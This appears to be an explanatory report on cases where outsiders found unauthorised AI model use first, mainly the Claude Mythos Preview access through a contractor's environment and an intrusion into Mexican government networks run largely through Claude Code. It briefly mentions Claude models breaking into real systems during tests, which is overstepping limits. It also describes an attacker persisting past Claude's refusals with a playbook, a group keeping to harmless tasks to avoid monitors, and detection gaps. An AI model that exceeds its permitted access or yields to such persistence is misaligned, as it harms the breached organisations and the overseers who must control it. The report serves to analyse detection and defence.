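# When outsiders report unauthorised use of an AI model before its developer notices

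## Why outsiders sometimes discover unauthorised use first

Developers of large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly sell access to them over the internet. A customer opens an account and sends a request, called a prompt, to the model, which runs in a data centre and returns an output. The developer's terms limit who may use the model and for what purposes. Use is unauthorised if the user isn't entitled to access the model or uses it for a purpose the terms forbid.

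Developers detect much unauthorised use themselves. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), though the number of bans doesn't measure how much the company missed. Sometimes a journalist, researcher, victim, customer or authority reports unauthorised use first, even though the developer's or a partner's computers usually processed every request. This happens because of what the records contain and who keeps them.

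### Misuse by people, and models that act on their own

The simplest case is a person who has no right to use the model. They may have a stolen API key (the long password that a program sends with each request), a contractor's login or an account in a false name. Their prompts can be harmless. The group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, in April 2026 used it regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to the Bloomberg story summarised in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

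An authorised account holder can also use the model for a forbidden purpose. In *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, the security writer Bruce Schneier relays a finding by the Israeli start-up Gambit Security that someone had Claude look for weaknesses in Mexican government networks and write programs to exploit them. Knowing whose account it is helps little in such a case, because the developer has to judge what the person is asking for.

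A developer has little control over how people use downloaded copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the person running the copy needs no account and sends the developer no data.

Unauthorised use differs from cases where a model acts without permission but the people running it are authorised to do so. In a notice accompanying *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic mentions three incidents, which it had reported on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's incident that month with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, also involved the developer's own model. It is relevant to outside reports because the record of how people detected and disclosed it is the fullest available.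 But OpenAI had no unauthorised user to spot, so the incident offers little evidence about how to recognise impostors.

### What the developer can see

A request to a model that the developer runs itself comes with a login or key, which ties it to an account and so, usually, to billing details and a contact address. OpenAI also logs changes to the users, projects, API keys and settings of organisations that use its API, the interface through which programs reach its models. These records identify the account but not the person using it.

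The text of the exchange usually goes into a log as well. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs the logs to protect its services or other people. The logs can include prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers.

Nobody could read all of this traffic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) refers to trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The company's classifiers are mostly versions of Claude, prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations during a conversation. When a classifier flags a conversation, the system can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from replying. Anthropic also investigates patterns of violations and may warn the account holder or close the account.

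A single exchange often looks harmless, so developers look across many. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for account-level signs of trouble. It also compares an account's activity with typical usage, which can expose a sudden spike.

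Where Anthropic's retention rules for its most capable models apply to business customers, no employee can read a stored conversation by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Customers have good reason to want these limits, but they also mean that misuse which triggers no flag may begin and end without anyone at the developer reading any of it.

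These detection systems look for harmful content and unusual behaviour, and someone who uses another person's valid login to ask ordinary questions may show neither. Anthropic acknowledges that theft of business customers' credentials is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Such monitoring needs a baseline of normal use, and one more tester would hardly stand out on a contractor's account that several people already use for testing.

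### Where the view narrows

Contractors matter because many have their own access. A vendor environment is a set of systems, run by a contractor or supplier, through which people can reach the developer's model. The developer may have every prompt sent through these systems but see only the vendor's account, while the vendor has the list of people using that account and their login records. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the Mythos group was a third-party contractor.

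A developer may also be unable to see prompts sent through a cloud reseller. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out models from several developers, and AWS states that those developers have no access to the accounts where the models run. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models, for up to 30 days by default. AWS runs automated checks on the traffic, and its own staff may review what a classifier has flagged. It does not share the retained prompts and outputs with the developer. An earlier version of the document ruled out human review and allowed AWS to share only anonymised classifier metrics with developers.

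Microsoft has a similar arrangement in Foundry, its service for renting out models. OpenAI cannot see the prompts and outputs of the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts there, and Microsoft employees do any human review. But knowing which cloud company is involved is not enough to tell who holds the logs. Anthropic also sells Claude Platform on AWS, where it handles the retained data itself. After an outside report, a developer may therefore need to find out which product the person used before it knows whose records to ask for.

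Some customers have arranged for the developer to keep nothing. Under zero data retention the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs. Automated checks still run, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing ones evaluate each interaction individually, and OpenAI's staff cannot review the content. The customer takes on responsibility for its own users' conduct. If a journalist rings three weeks later, OpenAI can look up which keys existed and who changed the settings, since those administrative logs survive, but it has no transcript to read. (Images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception.)

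Both companies have been trying to solve this problem. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days' retention for the Fable and Mythos models, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers using Fable. OpenAI's newer system, Private Safety Processing, searches for patterns across related interactions while the customer keeps control of the stored text. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but none of the content. Anthropic's counterpart, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, sends flags to the customer, whose own staff then handle them. Such designs may well catch more than checks on single exchanges, but the customer holds the readable evidence, so any investigation by the developer depends on the customer's willingness to share it.

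When someone runs a downloaded copy of a model, the developer has no traffic to monitor. If the copy runs on rented machines, the cloud company may have some records, but AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b from the data retention it applies to OpenAI's other models.

### What an outsider may hold instead

As part of its monitoring, Anthropic compares industry reports and public code repositories with its internal data, and watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. An outsider with direct evidence can still discover unauthorised use first, because they may know something that isn't in the company's logs.

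Outsiders sometimes discover unauthorised use first because they know who is using the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on documentation and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Such a source can tell a reporter that the people in a private forum never had permission, which no classifier could work out from innocent prompts.

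An attacker's own files can show what the attacker was trying to do. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Gambit had transcripts of the Mexican attacker's exchanges with Claude. Claude objected to instructions to delete logs, replying that legitimate bug-bounty work, in which people hunt for security flaws for a reward, gives no reason to hide. The attacker then gave up the back-and-forth and supplied a detailed playbook, which worked. Investigators can also use such files to connect sessions that the attacker spread over several accounts, or over models from different companies, where each company would see only its own part.

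A hired security tester and an intruder may type the same prompts, so a developer reading them has to guess which of the two wrote them. But the owner of a damaged system knows whether they had agreed to a test.

An outsider's report can still be wrong. A source can exaggerate, a screenshot can be forged, and a wrecked server may hold no trace of which model wrote the commands. The developer can check the report against its logs if they still exist. In the Mexican case, Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts.

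### The base rate in ordinary computer security

Companies have long learned from outsiders that attackers had entered their networks. Mandiant's annual *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions that the incident-response firm, part of Google Cloud, investigated in 2025. Organisations first found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. An external entity told them in 34%, down from 43%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. The attackers' share was higher in ransomware cases, at 44%, because extortionists have to contact the victim to get paid.

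Organisations took longer to discover intrusions when they learned of them from outsiders. The median dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a system before anyone detects the intrusion, was 14 days overall. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives a median of 25 days where the organisation learned through external notification and nine where it detected the intrusion itself. Internal teams presumably miss the stealthiest intrusions and leave them for others to find, so the difference does not show that outsiders are slow. Stealth can delay detection for a long time, and the median in espionage cases was 122 days.

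The sample is not representative. The figures come from Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), a vice president of the firm, puts this work at more than 500,000 hours in 2025. The data cover only organisations that learned of a break-in and brought in Mandiant, so they leave out intrusions that nobody has noticed. They also leave out intrusions that a company's own staff found and cleaned up without help, and counting those would probably raise the share of intrusions discovered internally.

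Misuse of a model also differs from a break-in. A company with an intruder on its network is the victim, and something may eventually stop working. An AI developer whose customer attacks a third party may suffer no damage at all, so it lacks the symptoms that lead a victim to investigate. The 34% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often AI developers hear from outsiders first. But even among organisations that can call in a leading response firm, a third of known intrusions came to light through an external entity, so one outside report is weak evidence that a developer was careless.

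Mandiant's warning about logs applies more directly to AI developers. Mandiant considers the standard 90 days of retention too short to work out the scope of an intrusion, because cases involving one stealthy backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average. The AI developers usually keep logs for 30 days. If somebody misused a model for 25 days before an outsider reported it, the earliest prompts would be due for deletion in five days.

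### The five dates

How well a developer performed in any one case depends on when things happened, and five dates cover most of that timeline. Suppose a developer called Alder lets a contractor test an unreleased model. One of the contractor's employees posts a shared login in a private chat, and friends begin using it that day.

| Date | In the example | What could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The use began | 3 March | Alder's request logs, the chat messages |
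| An outsider found it | 19 March | The notes of a reporter who saw screenshots |
| The developer learned of it | 24 March | The reporter's call to Alder |
| The use stopped | 26 March | The last request in the logs |
| The developer gave a public account | 2 April | The published statement |

The detection gap, the time between the start of the use and the developer learning of it, was 21 days. The reporter knew about the use five days before Alder did, perhaps because the reporter was still checking the story. Containment, which means stopping the use and closing the route that allowed it, took two days. Alder could have cut off the shared login within an hour of the call, but the contractor could then have handed out another, so on 26 March the two companies also replaced shared logins with individual ones. The public statement came nine days after the call. With logs kept for 30 days,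 the prompts from 3 March would have expired on the day of the statement unless Alder had set them aside.

Real cases seldom follow this order. A reporter may publish before calling the developer, or the developer may make a statement while the use is still going on. This is one reason to treat containment and communication as separate stages of the response. People can disagree about whether the developer "learned" of the use when an email reached its press office, when a security engineer opened it, or when someone confirmed that it was true. The answer can affect money and legal duties, because reporting laws set the deadline for notifying an authority from when the developer becomes "aware". The day the use began is often the last of the five dates to be worked out, and it may remain a guess if the logs are gone.

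## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: a journalist reports the access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Selected organisations could use it under a programme called Project Glasswing to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), eight large companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, received a preview along with about 40 other organisations. According to Hart's *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (The Verge, 2026), the US National Security Agency reportedly had access and the Treasury wanted it, but CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, appeared to have been left out.

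On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos without permission since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier.

Anthropic had given good reasons for keeping the model from people like them. The company had used it to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla said that a preview of the model had helped it identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports both results. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Even if Altman had a point, it's fair to judge Anthropic's security by the company's own account of the danger.

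### Two leaks the month before

Anthropic had already exposed some internal information that spring. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had left close to 3,000 files where anyone could open them. The files included a draft blog post about a powerful new model, which Anthropic called both Mythos and Capybara. Days later, the company accidentally published around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool.

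Neither leak let anybody use a model, so neither counts as unauthorised use, and no published account links them to the April access. But the exposed files revealed Mythos's existence before Anthropic was ready to announce it, which may help explain why a forum that hunts for unreleased models was prepared on the first day.

After the source-code leak, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about the leak and why the company had rolled back certain internal safety protocols. According to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026), published five days before the launch, he was also worried that attackers would use the coming Mythos model.

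### What the source showed Bloomberg

Gizmodo reported that Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person who claimed to belong to the group. The person sent screenshots and gave a live demonstration of the model. Davies (2026) reports in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* that the members belonged to a channel on Discord, a chat platform, where people look for information about unreleased AI models. The group used the access one member had as a worker at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It also guessed the new model's online location, drawing on data from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training-data company.

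The source said that the group had used Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that the group said it was building simple websites, among other things. Hart writes that the members kept to such modest uses because they wanted to play with a new model and thought that cybersecurity tasks might alert Anthropic.

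A live demonstration is good evidence that the person giving it could reach the model that day, but it can't establish when the access began, how often the group used it or what for. Screenshots can carry earlier dates, but people can forge them, and the source chose which ones to hand over. Reuters, whose story Arab News carried, wrote that Bloomberg had also cited documentation, but did not describe it.

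Much of the rest therefore depends on one anonymous person's word, including the size of the group, its regular use of the model and its avoidance of cybersecurity. So does the claim, reported by SiliconANGLE, that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

The source had reason to describe the use as harmless, because it was unauthorised, and to exaggerate how much early access the group had, because members of the forum prize it. Neither motive proves that the source lied. The demonstration makes it hard to dismiss the central claim, that outsiders were using Mythos, and Anthropic didn't deny it. Anthropic could check whether the use was harmless more easily than any reporter could, by looking for the prompts in its own logs or asking the vendor for them. It doesn't seem to have published the result of any such check.

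### The five dates

Press accounts differ on the timing. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* puts the reports only a week after the release. Bloomberg dated the start of the access to 7 April and its own story to 21 April, and Reuters repeated those dates.

| Date | What is public | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The use began | 7 April 2026 | Bloomberg's source and documents. Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. |
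| An outsider found it | Never made public, but no later than 21 April | Bloomberg published its story that day |
| The developer learned of it | Never made public, but no later than 21 April | Anthropic gave Bloomberg a statement for the story |
| The use stopped | Never made public | None |
| The developer gave a public account | 21 April, in a brief statement | No fuller account appears to exist |

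If the source was right about 7 April, the detection gap was at most 14 days, compared with a median of 25 days for ordinary break-ins that victims learned of from outsiders. The gap ended because a member of the group talked to a reporter, and it might have lasted for months if everyone had kept quiet. The 14 days are therefore weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic could detect this kind of use by itself.

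It is less clear when the group's access ended. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, but he was probably repeating what had been true when Bloomberg did its reporting. His statement is therefore weak evidence that the group could still use Mythos two days after the story appeared. Anthropic may have cut the group off within an hour of the reporter's call, or much later.

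The company probably still had time to save the evidence when Bloomberg published its story. It now keeps prompts to Mythos models for 30 days by default. If it already did so in April, the earliest prompts would not have been deleted until about 7 May, 16 days after the story.

### Anthropic's statement, clause by clause

An Anthropic spokesperson gave Bloomberg a one-sentence statement, which other outlets quoted. The company also made a second point, which those outlets mostly paraphrased.

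Anthropic said it was "investigating", but didn't say when the inquiry had begun, whether its own staff or the vendor's were running it, or whether anyone would publish the results.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview". By writing "claiming", the company acknowledged the allegation without accepting that it was true. Gizmodo kept this distinction, writing that Anthropic had confirmed receiving a report. In that sentence, Anthropic named only Mythos Preview and neither confirmed nor denied the source's claim of access to other models.

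Anthropic placed the alleged access in "one of our third-party vendor environments". This is the most informative part of the statement, since it also shows that Anthropic has several such environments. Read strictly, though, the location is still part of the claim under investigation. The company didn't name the vendor or describe its work.

Techopedia's unnamed sources linked the activity to an external development platform, not to the production API that Anthropic's customers normally use. If they were right, Anthropic's ordinary customer logs may have missed some of the detail, and an investigator would also have needed the platform's records.

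The second point, in Davies' paraphrase, was that there was currently no evidence that Anthropic's systems were affected or that the activity had gone beyond the vendor environment. The Next Web instead wrote of Anthropic's "core systems", and SiliconANGLE wrote that there was no "indication" of wider activity, so it would be unwise to infer much from any single word.

The word "currently" still matters, because the inquiry may have been only hours old, and a lack of evidence means little until someone has looked in the right places. The word "systems" matters more. Someone who sends prompts to Mythos through a vendor's login is using Anthropic's model, presumably on computers that Anthropic runs or rents, but Anthropic evidently didn't count this as an effect on its systems. It probably meant its internal networks, its customers' data and perhaps the model's trained parameters, which a thief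 could use to run a copy of Mythos elsewhere. On that reading, the statement would still be accurate even if the group had used the model every day for two weeks.

The same goes for the assurance that the activity had stayed inside the vendor environment, which covers where the activity happened but not how much of it there was.

Hill pointed out in *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* that Anthropic hadn't confirmed how many people had used the model or for how long. The company also didn't say whether anyone had reviewed the logs or whether it had ended the access.

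Some of this silence is reasonable. A company that hasn't finished counting users shouldn't publish a number, and an early guess that turns out to be wrong may do more harm than a gap. But Anthropic would have known whether it had disabled the vendor's access, and whether it had started on the logs, because these were its own actions. It could have disclosed both on the first day without waiting for any findings, unless it was deliberately leaving the route open in order to watch the group. (Whether it had to notify any authority is a separate, legal matter.)

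Anthropic had been much more definite three weeks earlier, after the source-code leak. Its spokesperson told Fortune that "no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved or exposed" and blamed human error in packaging the release. The company had built that package itself and could check its contents. In April, a vendor had some of the facts and strangers on Discord had the rest, so a more cautious statement made sense at first. But Anthropic seems not to have followed it with a fuller one, which is harder to justify.

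### Should Anthropic have noticed?

The best-known criticism came from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who told Hart that Anthropic can "log and track model use", which should let it stop unauthorised access, especially in such a limited rollout. He also called the failure "entirely imaginable" and said the security industry had routinely dealt with such problems for 20 years. Hart concluded that Anthropic evidently hadn't been monitoring closely enough.

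The complaint that Anthropic let the group in is easier to sustain than the complaint that it failed to notice the group afterwards. Hart pointed out that the breach at Mercor was public knowledge before Anthropic released Mythos, so the company had reason to expect that outsiders knew something about where it kept its models. Keeping a model's location secret protects very little once people can guess it, so access has to depend on a check of whether each account may use that particular model. Either no such check existed or the contractor's access passed it. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio Technologies, told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release had failed "at its weakest link" before the model's capabilities became an issue.

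Anthropic has a better defence for failing to notice the unauthorised use. The requests came through a legitimate vendor, and the person whose access the group used worked for a contractor, so a search for stolen or unknown credentials might have found nothing.

How far this excuses Anthropic depends on whether the contractor was permitted to use Mythos, which nobody has made public. If it was, the group's requests arrived among legitimate requests for the same model. Otherwise, every request for Mythos from that contractor broke the rules, and Anthropic could have caught the first one by checking it against a list of the models each account was permitted to use. The group had to guess where the model was, which suggests that the member had no instructions for reaching it and so perhaps no Mythos work to do. This is weak evidence, because a contractor may assign a project to one team without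 telling the others.

Another defence is that many people had legitimate access. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies likely had it. "It was bound to happen," he said. His figure is an estimate, and it bears more on how likely a leak was than on the chance of spotting one. Anthropic could presumably sort its traffic by organisation, so activity from a thousand engineers at Microsoft wouldn't hide a few strangers in another company's environment.

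Lindner's estimate undermines one version of the criticism, that Anthropic could simply have checked each user's name against a short list. Anthropic had a short list of organisations, but it may not have had a list of the people in them. An episode in June suggests that it knew little about individual users, at least of its later models. The Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* recounts that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The comparison with April is loose, because nationality is harder to check than a name.

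The group's choice of tasks also made it harder to catch. A classifier that looks for attempts to attack computers wouldn't flag a request for a simple website. This is a good defence of Anthropic's misuse classifiers but a weaker answer to Olejnik, because tracking who uses a model doesn't require judging what they ask for. Harmless requests can also be suspicious, depending on where they come from. Glasswing partners had the model for defensive security work, so a long run of website-building at one of them might have looked odd, but the same requests would look like an ordinary test at a contractor that evaluates models.

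Olejnik is probably right that Anthropic had the means to detect the group. But in addition to logs, the company needed to know which people and tasks to expect at each vendor, and there is no public evidence about whether it knew this.

### What a short list of users makes visible

Restricting a model to a few organisations makes unusual activity easier to investigate. If 50 organisations each register 40 people, and an automated check wrongly flags 1% of those 2,000 users each day, it produces 20 false alarms a day, few enough for staff to ask about each one. On a service with a million users, the same check would produce 10,000 a day, and the developer would have to raise the threshold until the check missed most cases as inconspicuous as this one.

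The table shows the main signals a short, named list would provide, and how each might have worked against the Discord group.

| Signal | What the developer needs | Would it have caught this group? |
|---|---|---|
| An account requests a model outside its assignment | A list of accounts permitted to use each model | Yes, on the first request, if the contractor had no Mythos work |
| One login appears on several people's devices | Individual logins, with device and network records | Probably, if the members shared a login |
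| Someone tries and fails to reach the model | Logs of refused requests | Possibly, since the group reportedly tried several strategies |
| A vendor can't account for some sessions | A regular list of sessions that the vendor compares with its own work records | Probably, if the vendor compared them promptly |
| The tasks don't fit the assigned work | A description of the work and access to the prompts | Unlikely, since websites are plausible test tasks |

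Some of these signals are less useful on the first day of a release. Device patterns, working hours and volume of use have to be compared with a baseline, and nobody had one for Mythos on 7 April. Dozens of organisations were presumably trying it out at once, so a sudden burst of activity from a new user would have looked normal. A developer can, however, check accounts against a list of permitted ones from the first request.

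When a developer asks a vendor about an unusual session, someone other than the session's user has to confirm it, preferably a manager who knows what work the team was doing that day. One member of this group worked for the vendor, and if Anthropic had asked that person whether an unusual session was theirs, they might well have said yes. Even a manager's confirmation can be wrong if the manager is careless or the insider has a believable explanation.

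Most of these checks work without anyone reading a prompt. That matters for a programme like Glasswing, where partners were using the model to look for unpatched weaknesses in their own products and had good reason to keep the results private. Anthropic could have required named users and individual logins without asking to see what they typed. The work of registering each person and removing those who left would have fallen mainly to the partners and vendors. That seems a modest burden for access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

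### What has come out since April

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no later public account of the access. Anthropic doesn't seem to have named the vendor, published the findings of its inquiry or said when the group lost access, and no authority seems to have announced an inquiry of its own.

It therefore remains unknown whether anyone else got in the same way. Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Hart that the case illustrated how many people might be able to do it. Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software, an application security firm, compared Anthropic's marketing of Mythos to a challenge in a hacking contest, which would tend to attract more attempts. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum had got in, China already had too. That doesn't follow, because the group depended on a member with a contractor's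 access. A state could recruit or bribe such a person, but the April case is no evidence that one did.

Members of Congress have asked Anthropic detailed questions about other events. On 10 August, 22 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Amodei about the three tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The letter, which the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published, wasn't about unauthorised users, but the members wanted the same kind of information that is missing about the Discord group. They asked when each incident began, when Anthropic learned of it and when the company fully stopped it. They also asked what logging the outside evaluator, a company called Irregular, had in place. (No published account links Irregular to the Discord group.)

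In September, Anthropic changed how it monitors business customers' use of its strongest models by introducing the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). The company doesn't appear to have presented this system as a response to the April access. A monitor that looks for harmful requests would probably have missed the Discord group if its members really were building simple websites.

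## The Mexican government intrusions, 2025–2026: a security firm reports the misuse

The forum members who reached Mythos kept to requests that looked harmless. Whoever broke into Mexican government systems from December 2025 was an ordinary Claude user who claimed to have permission. The intruder attacked live networks and took data, which misuse monitors look for, but a security firm seems to have found out first.

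### What Gambit published

On 25 February 2026, Gambit Security (2026) announced $61 million in funding and its findings on Mexico in the same press release. According to Gambit, an attacker broke into the federal tax authority in late December 2025 and then into other public bodies, taking about 150 gigabytes of tax records, civil registry files and voter data. The attacker also built a system that forged official tax certificates from live data. Gambit published a longer technical report on 10 April.

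Gambit put the number of exposed identities at about 195 million. Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so if the figure is right, the records must include companies, dead people or several entries for the same person.

The number of victims varies even within the press release, which lists nine government institutions under the headline but ten government bodies and a financial institution in the text. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* (2026) gives at least ten agencies, including the financial institution. The technical report again gave nine, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

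Sources also give different end dates. Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026) reports that the activity lasted roughly a month, which would put its end in late January, while the technical report puts it in mid-February. The press release may explain the difference, since it gives a month as the time the attacker took to reach all the victims, not the length of the campaign. Gambit has described the attacker both as one person and as a group of probably fewer than five.

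According to the technical report, the attacker ran about 75% of the remote commands through Claude Code. VPN Central lists 1,088 recovered prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions on the victims' live systems. A separate program sent data from 305 internal servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and produced 2,597 reports on what the data contained.

The 75% figure counts commands, so it doesn't measure how much of the work the AI did. Somebody still chose the targets, and one well-chosen instruction can matter more than a hundred routine commands. Gambit wrote in its press release that AI had "functioned as the operational team", but in its technical report, which Thomson Reuters quotes, it called the campaign "a hybrid, human-directed operation". The second description fits the numbers better, because at about five commands per prompt, a person was stepping in often.

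### How Gambit came to hold the conversations

Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to monitor hackers' online activity. According to Bloomberg, they found publicly available evidence of several recent or continuing attacks, including a set of files that contained long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Check Point, another security company, wrote that the material came from servers the attacker controlled, so the attacker had apparently left working files publicly accessible.

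Discovery therefore depended on the attacker's carelessness, which seems to be common. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found exposed servers in two later campaigns in Latin America and considers such mistakes the most reliable way to track less skilled attackers. But a developer can't count on them, since a password on the server might have kept Gambit out.

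The files also showed Gambit how the attacker used the two AI companies' models together, which neither company could see. Anthropic could see commands against government networks, while OpenAI could see a program submitting documents and asking for structured summaries in Spanish, which on its own may have looked like office work. The attacker then fed those summaries back to Claude to plan the next step.

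### The five dates

| Date | What is public | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The use began | Late December 2025 | The attacker's files, as Gambit read them |
| An outsider found it | Late February 2026, or somewhat earlier | Dragos, a security firm that helped Gambit, gives late February |
| The developers learned of it | Never made public, but no later than 25 February | Both companies gave Bloomberg statements for its story |
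| The use stopped | Late January or mid-February 2026 | Bloomberg's story and Gambit's technical report. Neither company has dated its bans. |
| The developers gave a public account | 25 February, in brief statements | Bloomberg's story |

If Gambit's contact was the first that the companies knew of the campaign, the detection gap was about two months.

The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI had noticed anything before Gambit contacted them. In Bloomberg's paraphrase, Anthropic "investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved", which suggests that Gambit's claims prompted the investigation. OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules but didn't say when. It could have spotted them in January or found them in its logs after Gambit got in touch.

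According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government...*, Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote that Claude resisted some requests throughout the campaign and asked for evidence of authorisation. These refusals don't show that Anthropic had noticed the misuse, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at its developer hearing about it. Still, if an account kept returning to government networks, repeated refusals would have been a good reason for a person to review the account.

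Dragos' *AI in the Breach* puts Gambit's recovery of the files in late February, after the last activity in Gambit's technical report. If both dates are right, Anthropic had little left to disrupt by the time Gambit could have alerted it. Anthropic might already have noticed the misuse itself and closed the accounts in mid-February. More likely, Dragos gave an imprecise date for the recovery, because otherwise Gambit had only days to find the files, read a thousand prompts, contact both companies and publish. Anthropic could clear this up by giving the day it banned the accounts.

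### Two companies' replies

Both companies banned accounts, and neither said how many. Their statements otherwise had little in common.

Anthropic conceded that its safeguards had failed. Its representative told Bloomberg that the hacker had kept trying until Claude complied, though Claude still refused some demands after the attacks began. The representative said that the company feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude so that it can learn from them. The representative also said that a recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, included "probes" that can disrupt misuse, but did not claim that they would have stopped this attacker. Opus 4.6 was already available when Gambit published its findings, so Anthropic is very unlikely to have added the probes in response to them.

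OpenAI did not concede any failure, saying that its tools had refused to comply with the attempts it identified. It also said that it valued "the outreach from Gambit Security".

OpenAI's claim about refusals is hard to reconcile with Gambit's evidence. Gambit counted 2,597 reports that GPT-4.1 had produced, and Dragos, which examined some of the attacker's files, also found OpenAI's models processing stolen data. Perhaps OpenAI's models refused requests to help with hacking but accepted requests to summarise documents. The claim would then be accurate about the attempts OpenAI was describing, but a reader who saw only that claim would conclude that the attacker had got no help from OpenAI's models.

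Neither company seems to have followed up with a fuller account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a collection of case studies, came out on the same day as Gambit's findings, but in April VPN Central could find no post by either company that directly addressed the Mexican case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but none of its cyberattack case studies matches the Mexican campaign.

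Anthropic described those cases as the most notable and novel it had found, so it's odd that a theft on this scale didn't qualify. The company was willing to include cases that outsiders had brought to it. In the same publication, it credits a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, with leading it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

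It's also unclear how much the bans achieved. In April, Unit 42 observed an intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation, part of a campaign that also affected federal ministries and water utilities. The attackers' infrastructure was still running in June. They had installed NextChat, an interface for using models from several companies, so they could lose an account at one company and carry on with another. Unit 42 discusses the campaign alongside Gambit's findings but doesn't establish that the same people were responsible for both.

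### What the Mexican agencies confirmed

None of the agencies Gambit named appears to have confirmed a breach. Bloomberg reported most of the replies below and updated its story after the tax authority responded.

| Public body | Its reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | It reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach | Intruders can delete or avoid logs |
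| National electoral institute | It had identified no unauthorised access in recent months | It may have missed an intrusion |
| Jalisco state government | It denied a breach and said that only federal networks were affected | If so, a federal body did have a breach |
| Monterrey's water utility | It detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025 | Dragos dates the intrusion there to January 2026 |
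| National digital agency | It called cybersecurity a priority and didn't comment on the breaches | Everything |
| Three other states and Mexico City's civil registry | None | Everything |

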